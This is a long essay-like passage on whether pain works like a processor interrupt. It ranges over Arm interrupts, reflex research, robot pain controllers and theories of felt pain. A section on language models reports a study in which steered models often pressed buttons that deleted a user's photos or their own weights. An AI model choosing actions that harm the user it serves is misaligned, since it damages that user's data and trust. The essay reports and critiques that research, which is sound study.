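Suppose a robot lawnmower bumps into a tree root while its processor is updating the display. The bump triggers an interrupt, so the processor pauses the update, backs the mower away, and then finishes the update. Few people would say that the mower feels the root, but the interrupt has done part of what pain does for a person who stubs a toe. How much of pain's role it fills depends on how the interrupt works.

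### From request to resumption

The *Armv8-M Exception Model User Guide*, published by the processor designer Arm (2023), describes the sequence. The mower's bump sensor first sends a request to the interrupt controller, a circuit built into the processor. The controller marks the request as pending, so the main program never has to check the sensor.

The controller then compares the request's priority with that of the processor's current task. A lower number means a higher priority. Suppose the mower's designer gave the bump sensor priority 1 and the keypad priority 3. Either can interrupt a display update, which is ordinary work and ranks below both. A key press has to wait if the processor is already responding to a bump.

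Before it switches, the processor copies the numbers it is working with into memory, along with the address of the instruction it should return to. It then looks up the bump sensor in a table to find the address of a short program, called a handler, and runs that program. The handler stops the wheels and reverses the mower. A request with a higher priority can interrupt the handler, in which case the processor saves the handler's numbers and return address too. When the handler finishes, the processor restores the numbers it saved from the display update and continues the update from where it stopped.

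Each step has a rough counterpart in pain, although people save their place less reliably than a processor does. The resemblance is closer when the cause persists. If the sensor is still sending its request when the handler returns, the processor goes straight back into the handler and never finishes the display. This is close to the chronic interruption that Eccleston and Crombez described in patients.

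### Beyond the mask

A programmer can block the bump sensor by disabling its interrupt. The programmer can also raise the priority of the current work, for instance while the mower is saving its settings, so that the sensor's request stays pending until the work is done.

According to Arm, the non-maskable interrupt is always enabled and has a fixed priority of −2, with lower numbers ranking higher. The highest priority a programmer can assign to an ordinary interrupt is 0, so raising the current work to 0 holds back the bump sensor but not a non-maskable warning that the power is failing. Only a reset, at −4, and certain serious faults, at −3, rank higher than the non-maskable interrupt. Microchip's reference page *Exception Types* gives a slightly stricter rule, under which only a reset can preempt it.

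An interrupt is non-maskable because of its wiring and a number that software can't change, regardless of the signal's strength. But the handler is still an ordinary program and may do nothing. On Commodore's home computers of the 1980s, the RESTORE key triggered a non-maskable interrupt, but the handler ignored it unless the user was holding down a second key. The processor could not avoid being interrupted, but it could then carry on with its work, much as a person might notice every stab of pain from a bad knee and keep running.

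Pain is more like an ordinary interrupt with a high priority, since hunger, fear and even a well-rehearsed colour can sometimes hold it back.

### Many goals and one processor

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon responded to the complaint that computer models of thinking leave out emotion. He argued that people need interrupts for the same reason computers do. He considered a creature that has many needs but can do only one or a few things at a time. If every need could wait, the creature could queue its goals and finish each before starting the next. But some needs have deadlines, and the creature can't predict when they will arise, so it needs a process that watches for them while it is busy and can interrupt what it is doing.

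Simon listed three sources of urgent needs: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming thoughts from memory. He identified emotion with the interrupt mechanism and its effects. He also thought learning could change which stimuli interrupt a person and how the person responds, so the mechanism need not be as fixed as a processor's wiring.

Simon's argument shows that a creature like this needs interrupts, but not that it has to feel them. He mentions feelings of emotion as one effect of sudden, intense stimuli, but his reasoning would work just as well without them. The mower meets his conditions in a small way, since it has several goals and one processor.

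In *Motives, Mechanisms, and Emotions* (1987), the philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguished a motive's insistence from its importance and urgency, a distinction that processors lack. He supposed that a filter protects attention, and he called a motive's power to get through it "insistence". Importance depends on what is at stake, and urgency depends on how soon the person has to act. A traveller may notice a trivial itch at once but forget all week to renew a passport, even when renewing it is important and urgent.

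The filter has to judge a motive's importance without using attention, because otherwise the judging would itself be the interruption that the filter exists to prevent. Insistence must therefore be a quick estimate of importance, and it will sometimes be wrong. The filter's threshold can also change. Someone carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler needs a higher threshold than someone watching television, and may not notice an itch at all.

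This describes pain better than a fixed number does. A weak shock disrupted volunteers more when they had heard that a severe one was coming, so the same shock had become more insistent. A signal can also be insistent without being important, as when the White House orders a pizza on a priority line in Klein and Martínez's example. In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that any intelligent system with several motives and limited powers is likely to have emotions if it lives in a changing world. By emotions they meant ways in which motives control and disturb thought. Someone who thinks an emotion must be felt could accept their whole design and still deny that the robot has any.

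### A leg without a brain

The human withdrawal reflex is so fast that feeling seems unnecessary for it. Researchers usually trigger it with an electric shock to the sural nerve near the ankle and record the response in a muscle at the back of the thigh. The part of the response that they link to pain typically appears between 90 and 150 milliseconds after the shock. The faster pain fibres carry signals at 15 metres a second, so a signal from the ankle would need about 100 milliseconds just to travel the metre and a half to the brain.

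Felt pain is harder to time. When people press a button as soon as they feel a laser pulse on the hand, the quickest responses take around 400 milliseconds. Researchers commonly attribute responses within about 650 milliseconds to the faster fibres and later ones to the slow fibres. These times include the time taken to press the button, so the pain must begin earlier, but reaction times can't show exactly when.

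The reflex and pain differ less in threshold than in timing. In 1977, Jean-Claude Willer found that the weakest shock that evoked the reflex was about as strong as the weakest one that people called painful. But when a doctor pricks the sole of someone whose spinal cord is severed, the leg may still bend, although the person is awake and reports no feeling there. This is the clearest human evidence that a noxious signal can make a limb move without being felt. It can't show whether an unfelt signal could interrupt someone's thoughts, because the injury stops the signal from reaching the brain.

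The spinal cord can aim a movement and learn from its results without the brain. A frog whose spinal cord has been cut off from its brain will use a hind leg to wipe an irritant off its skin. In 1980, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman put the irritant on a forelimb and found that the frog adjusted its aim when they moved the forelimb. James Grau and colleagues showed in 1998 that rats with severed spinal cords could learn to hold up a leg if it received a shock whenever it dropped. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not learn to do this.

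However, a spinal cord can't plan, so it can't send the frog to a pond to wash off the irritant, and it has no plans for the reflex to interrupt. The reflex is also unlike a person's decision to keep weight off a sprained ankle for three weeks and ask a friend to carry the shopping.

### Movement under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists have measured the gap between losing awareness and losing the response to injury. Their standard measure of a gas's strength, the minimum alveolar concentration, is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin. With common modern gases, people stop responding to spoken commands at roughly a third of that concentration. Between these two concentrations, a patient may not respond to speech but still move when cut.

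Animal experiments suggest that this movement depends mostly on the spinal cord. In 1993, Ira Rampil and colleagues disconnected the forebrains of rats and found that keeping the rats still took about the same concentration of gas as before. In the same year, Joseph Antognini and Kevin Schwartz delivered the gas to goats' brains but not to the rest of their bodies, and it took more than twice the usual concentration to stop the goats moving.

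A patient who doesn't respond to a command may still be conscious. Robert Sanders and colleagues (2017) used a cuff to keep muscle relaxant out of one forearm, so that patients under anaesthesia could still squeeze a hand. Of 260 patients, 12 squeezed on request after doctors had put a tube in their windpipe, and 5 of those signalled that they were in pain. Some patients who move during surgery may therefore feel something. But feeling can't explain movement in the rats without connected forebrains, unless what remained of their brains was enough for feeling.

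Anaesthesia also stops most of the mental activity that a signal could interrupt, such as reading or planning. Movement during surgery therefore can't show whether an unfelt signal would take over attention as well as move the body.

### Worms at a barrier

Weighing danger against food seems closer to what the hungry mice and the hermit crabs did. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can do this with 302 neurons. In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, D. Dipon Ghosh and colleagues (2016) put worms inside a ring of liquid so concentrated that it threatened to dry them out, with the smell of food coming from outside. Hungry worms were more willing to cross the ring than well-fed worms.

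Ghosh and colleagues traced this to a pathway in which a single type of neuron makes the worm's danger sensors more sensitive to the ring. Hunger suppresses this pathway, so the danger signal has less influence and the worm follows the smell of food more often. In effect, hunger lowers the priority of the threat, as it did for inflammatory pain in mice.

The worm's circuit is simple enough to draw on a page, and nothing in it requires the worm to feel anything. This weakens the inference from a trade-off to pain, but it isn't evidence that worms don't feel, since a circuit diagram of a human brain wouldn't obviously include feelings either. Worms can also learn to avoid a smell or taste that has accompanied something bad, so they don't differ from people by being unable to learn. The experiment doesn't show a worm comparing several routes before it moves, or protecting an injury long after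 the danger has passed.

### A robot arm that backs away

Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin built a similar priority scheme into a robot arm. In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System to Teach Robots How to Feel Pain and Reflexively React to Potentially Damaging Contacts* (2017), they use a fingertip sensor and a model of nerve endings in the skin to convert contact into a level of "pain". This level changes the arm's target position, how stiffly it holds that position and how much force its motors add.

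The robot's reaction depends on the level of pain. In light pain, the arm draws back until the contact ends and then returns. In moderate pain, it draws back faster and further. In severe pain, it goes limp, because something may be broken and more movement could make the damage worse.

Unlike a simple withdrawal reflex, going limp gives the arm crude protection after an injury. But the arm doesn't spare a damaged joint by using its other joints, as the cook spares the burnt hand by reaching with the other one. The controller also doesn't learn which people or objects to avoid. "Feel pain" in the title means that the controller classifies contacts by how damaging they are likely to be. An engineer can check every step from the sensor to the motors, and none of them requires the robot to feel the contact.

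### A direction for pain in language models

Nobody designed a pain signal for large language models, which learn to predict text. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for one in 25 models that are free to download. The models came from five families and had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about five kinds of pain: physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive. Their control sentences described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. At a given layer, they calculated:

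pain direction = average activation for pain sentences − average activation for control sentences

They then removed from this direction the main ways the control sentences differed from one another. A new sentence's score measures how far its activation lies along the direction. A randomly chosen pain sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen control sentence 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, even for sentences not used to calculate the direction.

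The pain direction has little similarity to the directions for fear and negative emotion, partly because sentences about both were among the controls subtracted to compute it. When the researchers measured every direction from neutral sentences instead, the similarity between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. Much of what the models represent about pain therefore overlaps with what they represent about bad feelings in general.

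The researchers also scored 420 short conversations on this direction. Insults, rejection and other harm aimed at the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above average, while a user's own suffering scored 0.60 below. The gap remained when they swapped the roles of user and assistant, and when they told the model it was a talking teapot, so the direction may just track harm to whoever speaks next rather than the model's own pain.

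### The relief button

Tagliabue and colleagues tested what the direction does by adding it to the models' activations while the models were writing, a method called steering. The prompts described dull events, such as putting receipts in a drawer, and ended with "I feel:". As the steering got stronger, the replies went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and then to nonsense. They hardly mentioned bodies.

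Such replies are weak evidence that a model feels anything. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so any test that relies on what they write risks being gamed. A task in which choices have downsides should be more informative. The researchers offered three versions of Qwen 2.5 a choice between two buttons in 44,280 trials. They had first retrained the models to stop replying that an AI has no feelings, because otherwise the larger ones rarely engaged with the task.

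In the first results, the models appeared to behave like an animal seeking a painkiller. Under steering, the two larger models often pressed a button that would "relieve" their pain but harm the user, which they almost never did without steering. They pressed it again in 24 to 72% of trials when the first press ended the steering, and in 88 to 97% when it secretly did nothing. This is the basis for the claim in the paper's subtitle that language models "act to relieve" harm.

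Controls in the current version of the paper undermine this interpretation. The gap in repeat presses was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with a random direction, so it reflects whether any steering is on. When relief carried no penalty, the 32-billion-parameter model chose it 56% of the time under the pain direction and 86% of the time without steering. It also chose harmful buttons even when they offered no relief.

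| What the 32-billion-parameter model chose | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights instead of turning on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer instead of an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

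These effects are large, but it isn't clear that they reflect preferences. On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked which would be worse. Tagliabue and colleagues now say they found no evidence of relief-seeking, and an independent replication reached the same conclusion. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction might correspond to inescapable pain, which can make animals stop trying to get away, or that steering may simply overload the model's decision-making. The inescapable-pain explanation needs its own test, because a theory that uses pain to explain both seeking relief and not seeking it would fit almost any result.

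The experiments also don't show an interrupt. The researchers add the direction to each new word the model processes, so a task never stops, gives way to another process and then resumes. Steering also didn't reduce the same model's accuracy on factual questions. It answered 138 of 200 correctly with steering and 137 without it. Tagliabue and colleagues list the capture of attention among the features of pain that still need study. They also caution that the harmful choices come from one family of retrained models, that the model may be playing a character in pain, and that nothing in the paper shows the state is conscious. The effects also depend on keeping the steering within a narrow range of strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the usual strength, the choices depended on which button came first.

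*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a related direction for punishment. Steering models along it makes them refuse, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. Backtracking is a little more like an interruption, because the model abandons something it has started, but the paper makes no claim about experience either.

### Thirteen indicators and a short program

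If behaviour is a poor guide, we can look for the right kind of mechanism instead. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects 13 candidate indicators of "valenced" experience, which is experience that feels good or bad, from other researchers' work. They range from a signal that trains the creature's slower learning systems to a model of the self that predicts how desirable future states will be. Two of them directly concern priority.

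A signal has an imperative profile when it carries more information about what to do than about the world. Campero illustrates this with Martínez and Klein's signalling game, in which a nail is under severe pressure, mild pressure or none. The best message depends on both the pressure and whether the tissue is inflamed, because inflamed tissue needs more protection.

| Pressure on the nail | Message if normal | Message if inflamed |
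|---|---|---|
| Severe | Protect with high priority | Protect with very high priority |
| Mild | Protect with low priority | Protect with high priority |
| None | No need to protect | Protect with low priority |

If all six cases are equally likely, the four messages have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 1.92 bits of uncertainty. Each message always produces the matching act, so it carries all 1.92 bits about what the creature will do. Knowing the pressure still leaves two equally likely messages, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the message carries only 1.92 − 1 = 0.92 bits about the pressure. Because it carries more information about the act than about the pressure, it counts as mainly imperative.

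But the table is a complete program for the sender. A programmer could put it in the mower in a few lines, with bumps in place of pressure and a worn blade in place of inflammation. The mower's messages would then have an imperative profile, but it would be no more plausible that the mower was in pain. Campero classes the indicator as necessary for valenced experience rather than sufficient, so this example doesn't refute it. Still, finding the profile in a machine is very little evidence that the machine feels pain.

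The other candidate is an intensity threshold, above which nociceptive signals become felt pain. Campero takes the idea from work by Baliki and Apkarian and connects it with soldiers who report no pain for hours or days after a wound. A threshold can be written in one line of a program, such as "if the reading is above 50, stop the blade," and smoke alarms work in the same way. The theory is presumably about thresholds in a nervous system that can already feel pain. In that case, the threshold determines when pain occurs, and something else has to explain why crossing it produces a feeling. Tagliabue and colleagues speculate that their narrow range of doses reflects a similar gate. Even if it does, many systems respond abruptly once a signal is strong enough.

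A related candidate comes from Manuel and Lenore Blum's "conscious Turing machine", in which many processors compete to place information in a small shared memory. Pain in this machine is information so intense that it is hard for anything else to get in. This is insistence again, but the Blums don't regard intensity alone as enough for consciousness. They regard the whole architecture as sufficient, including the broadcast from the shared memory to every processor and the machine's model of itself.

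Requiring several indicators makes the test harder to pass, though perhaps not by much. The last entry on Campero's list, which comes from animal research, requires sensors for harmful stimuli, a connection from those sensors to a part that combines information, flexible trade-offs, and learning by association. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* warns that very simple systems can satisfy criteria for sentience if we interpret them loosely. The mower could combine its bump sensor with its battery level, cross rough ground only when it badly needed to recharge, and learn that a steep slope usually comes before a bump. Anyone who still doubts that it feels the tree root has to say how much flexibility or learning would be enough, or what else is missing.

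## Arguments that the interrupt must be felt

The robot lawnmower backs away from a tree root without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling it. Several scientists have argued that an animal couldn't manage on unfelt signals like that. Others think an animal's feelings make no difference to what it does. *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought consciousness seemed to be "among the chronically unemployed", since people could apparently do everything they do with conscious minds just as well with unconscious ones.

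### A little red flag

In *The Greatest Show on Earth*, Dawkins (2009) asks why pain has to be so painful. If an animal picks up a red-hot cinder, its brain could painlessly raise the equivalent of a little red flag meaning "Don't do that again!", or its wiring could change so that it never picked up a cinder again. Neither would require agony that can last for days.

He says he has no decisive answer, but he suggests one, which comes to this:

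1. An animal has competing desires, so a warning of injury protects it only if the warning usually wins.
2. Animals would overrule a painless red flag more often than they overrule pain.
3. Animals that overrule such warnings tend to leave fewer descendants.
4. Natural selection therefore favours pain over red flags.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that people often endure a great deal of torture before they betray their comrades. A mutant whose brain only raised red flags, without causing pain, could easily hold out and would make an excellent spy. He suspects that in the wild this mutant would do worse than rivals who felt pain.

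The second premise is plausible if the red flag is a signal that the animal can notice and disregard, but a painless signal can also be powerful. The withdrawal reflex moves a limb before anyone can decide whether to move it, and a processor cannot ignore a non-maskable interrupt. If a red flag influenced an animal's choices as much as pain does, the animal would overrule it just as often. The answer also leaves out the other suggestion, about wiring, under which an animal that had stopped picking up cinders would have no warning to overrule.

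A different drawback of fixed wiring is that an animal is sometimes better off overruling a warning. Dawkins writes that natural selection would favour red flags only if animals never overruled them, but animals sometimes overrule pain too, as the hungry mice did. An animal needs a warning that overrides most other demands but gives way to a few, and Dawkins doesn't show that only a feeling could work like this.

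He also describes people with congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis, a rare genetic condition that leaves them without pain receptors in the skin and unable to sweat. They suffer burns, broken bones, scratched eyeballs and untreated appendicitis. Their joints wear out, as Miss C.'s did, and some of them set timers to remind themselves to move. A timer is a sort of learned red flag, and it's a poor substitute for pain. But these patients lack the nerve signals as well as the feeling, so we can't tell from their injuries which of the two they need most.

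People with pain asymbolia, who feel a pinprick but don't mind it, are more like the imagined mutants. A warning can therefore be felt and still be easy to overrule, so if feeling gives pain its power, that power must come from how unpleasant the feeling is.

### Brand's warning gloves

Brand (1993), in *Pain*, describes an attempt to build something like a red flag for people with leprosy. The disease destroys nerves in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. Brand and Yancey recall a patient, Sadan, whose feet had shrunk to half their normal length by the time he came for treatment in Vellore, India. Pressure sensors in gloves and socks would set off a warning when a patient put too much force on a numb hand or foot.

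The first warning was a sound. Patients heard it and carried on. A man turning a screwdriver too hard, for instance, would decide the glove was giving another false alarm and keep turning. Flashing lights worked no better. The team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, such as the armpit. Patients responded to the shocks, but when they wanted to do something that would cause one, they switched the system off first and back on afterward. Brand eventually gave up. The equipment was expensive and kept breaking down, it couldn't match the range of sensations in a healthy hand, and patients could always disobey its warnings.

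Klein, who holds that people can always ignore mere signals, could cite the sounds and the lights as examples. These examples don't show that a warning has to be felt, because the patients heard the sounds and saw the lights, so all three warnings were felt in the sense that matters here.

| Warning | Felt? | Unpleasant? | How a patient could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Not very | Ignore it |
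| Flashing lights | Yes | Not very | Ignore them |
| Electric shock | Yes | Yes | Switch it off |
| Ordinary pain | Yes | Yes | Rarely possible without drugs |
| Hypothetical glove that forces the hand open | No | No | Not possible while wearing it |

The shocks worked better than the sounds because they were unpleasant, but they failed because patients could switch them off. To test whether a warning has to be felt, the team would have needed something like the glove in the last row, which would stimulate the muscles of the numb hand so that the man dropped the screwdriver even if he wanted to hold on to it. Such a glove could be dangerous because it might also make him let go of a ladder, but a more sophisticated one could take the ladder into account.

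The gloves are good evidence that people who can choose whether to heed a warning need a motive to heed it. The shocks supplied a motive by hurting, but it was partly the wrong one, because patients tried to avoid the shock and didn't always avoid the injury, much as a person can take a painkiller and leave a bad tooth untreated. We can't tell from the gloves whether an unfelt signal could motivate someone or make motivation unnecessary.

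### Paying for a bid

Evolutionary explanations of pain often assume that an animal that cares what happens to it will try harder than one that doesn't. In 2021, Oren Kolodny, Roy Moyal and Shimon Edelman objected that this isn't enough, because engineers already build machines that try hard without feeling anything. Feehly (2021), in *Why Does Pain Hurt?*, gives the example of a self-driving car trained to avoid danger by a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. If a formula is enough for that, pain must have some other function for evolution to explain it.

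Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman base their proposal on the biology of signals. A peacock's tail reliably signals good health because a sickly peacock couldn't grow it. They suggest that something similar happens inside a brain. Many processes, called actors, each propose an action, and another process, the critic, decides which actor gets control. After a bee sting, one actor might propose swatting the bee and another doing nothing. Each actor bids some of the resources it has earned from past successes, and the critic usually chooses the highest bidder.

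If bids were free, every actor could bid the maximum every time and the critic would learn nothing from them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a cost prevents this. Suppose the winner pays its bid and then receives the benefit of its action:

new budget = old budget − bid + benefit

Swatting the bee brings a benefit of 8 and doing nothing brings 3. Both actors start with 20. The swatting actor bids 7, slightly less than its action is worth, while the do-nothing actor overbids at 12. The do-nothing actor wins, and its budget falls to 20 − 12 + 3 = 11. If it bids everything at the next sting, it wins again and is left with 11 − 11 + 3 = 3. After that it can't outbid the swatting actor, whose budget grows by 1 each time it wins.

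Edelman told Feehly that pain "seems to be the experience of a vital resource being depleted". On this proposal, actors would exaggerate if their bids used up nothing. Having to use up a real resource stops them, and pain is what using it up feels like.

The first step is less obvious for a brain than for peacocks. A peacock may gain by fooling a peahen, but the two actors in a brain share one body, so they live or die together. They might still exaggerate if the brain trained each of them only on its own success, but this is an assumption about how brains learn.

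The second step is sound, and it makes the third look unnecessary. The exaggerating actor loses influence because its budget falls. A short program could run the same auction and drain that budget just as quickly, so the loss wouldn't have to be felt. Kolodny and his colleagues could reply that losing a vital resource is pain, from the point of view of whoever is losing it, and that a number in a program isn't vital to anything. That would be a claim about what pain is, and they would need a separate argument for it, because the need for honest bids doesn't support it.

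Timing is also a problem for the proposal. In Feehly's account of the sting, the person's arm hits the bee before they are aware of the sting. The auction must then be over before the pain begins, so the pain can influence only later auctions. The proposal also seems to predict that pain will be worse when more is competing with it, since the winning bid would have to be higher. But many people find a toothache worse when they are lying awake at night with nothing else to do.

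### Eight out of ten for suffocation

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) identifies feeling with a certain kind of priority. Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks that consciousness began with feelings such as hunger and pain, and that sight and thought became conscious later.

On this view, reflexes and instincts meet most of the body's needs without any feeling. People breathe all day without noticing, for example. But an animal caught in a burning building, where ordinary breathing no longer clears enough carbon dioxide from the blood, has no instinct for the situation and has to try things. If it can register whether its state is getting better or worse, it can try something else before it is too late, and the view holds that it registers this by feeling it.

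Like Simon's creature with many needs, the animal has to prioritise. Solms and colleagues hold that an animal normally feels only its prioritised needs, which are the ones it is uncertain of meeting and has to act on voluntarily. In one of their examples, a person's bladder may fill during a long lecture, but unless the need becomes acute, the person feels it only at the end, when they can do something about it.

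Some theorists think that a prioritised need has everything that makes a state a feeling. It is good or bad from the animal's own point of view, as a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe. It stands out from the animal's other needs. It also differs from them in quality, so overheating that rates 8 out of 10 in urgency is not equivalent to suffocation that rates 8 out of 10. If an animal combined the two into a total of 16 out of 20, it could lower the total by moving away from a fire and still suffocate. It therefore has to keep the needs in separate categories. In their view, a system that tracks its needs in this way must feel like something from the inside.

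Each of these features occurs without any obvious feeling. Drought is bad for a tree in particular, not for the universe as a whole. A car has separate gauges for fuel and engine temperature, because a full tank won't cool an overheating engine. The mower's processor puts one signal ahead of the rest. Solms and colleagues could fairly answer that they make their claim only for all three features together. But they say they use words such as "subjective" in a deflationary sense, and "something it is like" means much more than that. The three features explain why an animal's needs should be its own, distinct and ranked. Getting from there to experience takes a further premise, which many philosophers would reject.

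They offer another reason to think that feelings must affect behavior. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped might behave exactly as before, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would presumably make fatal choices. They concede in a footnote that this shows only that feelings which are already conscious can't feel just any way.

Pain also seems to outlast uncertainty. A woman with a sprained ankle may know what is wrong and what to do, and have crutches and a free afternoon, but her ankle still hurts. Even a familiar shock kept disrupting volunteers' tasks. Some part of the woman's nervous system could remain uncertain about the ankle despite what she knows, but that claim is hard to test without a separate measure of that uncertainty.

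### An agent with three needs

Solms and colleagues are building a simulated agent on these principles. To stay "alive", it must meet three competing needs in a changing environment. One part of the software simulates the agent's body and surroundings. At each step, this part sends the agent a limited set of sensor readings, and the agent returns an action. The agent has no other contact with its body or the world.

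This boundary, called a Markov blanket, is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each can affect the other only through the blanket. The agent therefore has to estimate its needs and can get them wrong. It prioritizes the need that seems most pressing given its other needs and nearby opportunities, chooses a way to meet it, and adjusts its confidence as the results come in. Meanwhile, it handles the other two needs with fixed routines.

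The agent can't talk, so nobody can ask it how it feels. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on consciousness in animals and machines chose hedonic place preference as the most convincing test for consciousness in a non-human. Zebrafish, for example, keep returning to a place where they received a drug such as cocaine. The drug meets none of their bodily needs, so the natural explanation is that they like it. A comparable place for the agent would give it the sensor readings that used to predict a resource, but not the resource.

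Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep going back there until its unmet need became too great to mistake. They don't report running the test, and they say that passing it wouldn't show that the agent feels anything. An agent with no experience would also pass if a faulty sensor registered the "cocaine" as food.

The researchers rely instead on how the agent works. It acts on uncertain estimates of its own state, and they think its fluctuating confidence is what it would feel. But weather-forecasting programs also work with uncertain estimates. The researchers say the current agent doesn't represent its uncertainty, which is just a property of its estimates, like the spread of a set of numbers. They would probably reply that a creature doesn't need to represent a feeling to have it, because only the system itself can experience such states. That may be right, but then the agent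 can't provide evidence for the theory, since only someone who already accepts the theory has a reason to think the agent feels.

### Two thresholds

In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) define "functional sentience" so that engineers could build it or avoid building it. The definition requires a machine's sensory signals to be both assertoric and qualitative. The researchers don't claim that a machine with functional sentience would be fully conscious.

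An assertoric signal seems true and is hard to ignore, even when other evidence contradicts it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. A creature can tell without effort how similar a qualitative signal is to its other signals, for example that red is more like pink than like blue. The creature has to get these similarities from its own senses, so a machine that has only read about colours wouldn't qualify.

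They apply this to pain by taking away each property in turn. Suppose an agent receives a signal with the label "sharp pain" but can't tell whether it is more like a dull pain, an itch or the stroke of a feather. They think this isn't the kind of feeling that people know and care about. Now suppose the agent can tell, but as soon as it checks its finger and finds no damage, the signal stops affecting it. That isn't pain as people know it either. If a signal had both properties, they find it hard to imagine that it wouldn't distress the agent. For a pain signal p, they write the two conditions roughly as:

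α(p) ≫ ε and d(p, any other sensory signal) > δ

Here α(p) is the signal's intensity or priority, which must be far above ε, the threshold for a signal the agent can't ignore. The distance d measures how different two signals are, and it must exceed δ for them to count as distinct.

Demin and colleagues give no values for either threshold and no way to find them, so it's unclear what would count as failing. The second condition is also too strict as written. The distance between two pinpricks of nearly the same strength is tiny, so neither would count as a pain unless δ were even smaller. Demin and colleagues presumably mean that pains have to be distinct from other kinds of signal.

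The first condition may be too strict for people, who have mild pains that they can easily ignore but that still hurt a little. Wounded soldiers and hungry mice can apparently have noxious signals that hardly trouble them, but these cases fit the condition if the signals are unfelt.

A programmer could easily make the mower meet both conditions. They could describe each sensor's signal by two numbers, say (9, 1) for a bump, (2, 8) for a steep slope and (1, 2) for wet grass. The nearest signal to the bump is wet grass, at a distance of √(8² + 1²), or about 8. If the bump has a priority of 50, the mower meets both conditions when ε is 1 and δ is 3. Demin and colleagues could exclude the mower because they also require a central system that reasons about the world and checks sensory input against its existing knowledge. They suggest that language models have made such a system much easier to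 build.

Even with such a system, the two conditions don't account for unpleasantness. A sudden flash is hard to ignore and unlike anything else the agent senses, but it needn't hurt. A very sweet taste could also meet both conditions. Since distressing and delightful signals can pass the same thresholds, something else has to explain the difference between them.

### A feeling that explains

All of these proposals assume that feelings influence what animals do. The "sense making sense" hypothesis, published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in 2024, contradicts this. Its proponents use the term "causal assumption" for the view that a person lets go of a hotplate because it hurts. They think that unconscious brain processing causes both the movement and the pain, and that the pain serves to explain the movement to the person who makes it.

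In one proposed mechanism, a brain circuit receives a copy of the signals that are about to produce a movement and predicts the command to the muscles. A second circuit infers the most likely cause of that command, and the person experiences this inferred cause as pain. Because the circuits work by prediction, the pain can arrive as early as the movement, which would explain why the pain seems to cause it.

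Besides reflexes, the examples include four patients with epilepsy who grimaced, twisted and screamed during seizures but felt no pain. In another study, surgeons stimulated patients' brains during operations. Stimulating one area made patients move without wanting to or noticing that they had moved. Stimulating another gave them a desire to move, and a stronger current there made them believe they had moved when they hadn't.

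So the movements that usually accompany a feeling can occur without it. This supports what *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* calls conscious inessentialism, the view that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness. It's much weaker evidence for epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. Pain may still be what usually produces the behaviour, even if seizures and electrodes can produce it by another route.

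The proponents reject epiphenomenalism and say that feelings have a function. They imagine a "half-zombie" that finds itself writhing and grimacing without feeling any pain. While it tried to work out why, it might neglect something that could save its life. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that feelings don't cause behaviour. If feeling pain frees a creature to do something more useful, the feeling has changed what the creature does, even if it didn't pull the hand off the hotplate. They insist that a feeling constitutes an explanation and doesn't cause one, but an explanation with no effects wouldn't help the half-zombie.

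### The pleasures of burning

William James had already given an evolutionary argument against the view that feelings have no effects. *The social origins of consciousness* quotes his example of an imaginary animal that enjoys suffocating. If that pleasure made it hold its head under water, it would have "a longevity of four or five minutes". Real animals generally enjoy what is good for them and suffer from what harms them, and James argued that there would be no reason for this if pleasure and pain had no effects. Animals could then enjoy being burned and find breathing agonizing, yet still run from fires and keep breathing.

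James argues that feelings match benefit and harm fairly well, and that natural selection could have produced this match only if feelings affected behaviour. Most exceptions are consistent with his argument. Cocaine, for example, feels good and harms people, but human ancestors did not evolve with refined cocaine. *The value of consciousness* builds on James and proposes that experience evolved to signal, roughly, how good or bad a state is for the creature's survival and reproduction. The creature doesn't have to understand why rotten food is dangerous as long as the smell disgusts it.

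An epiphenomenalist can reject the second premise. Perhaps some law linking brain states to feelings guarantees that whatever state makes an animal run from fire also feels bad. Natural selection would then favour the brain state, and the bad feeling would come with it. But the law itself would still be a coincidence. It could have linked that brain state to delight, and epiphenomenalists have no explanation of why it didn't.

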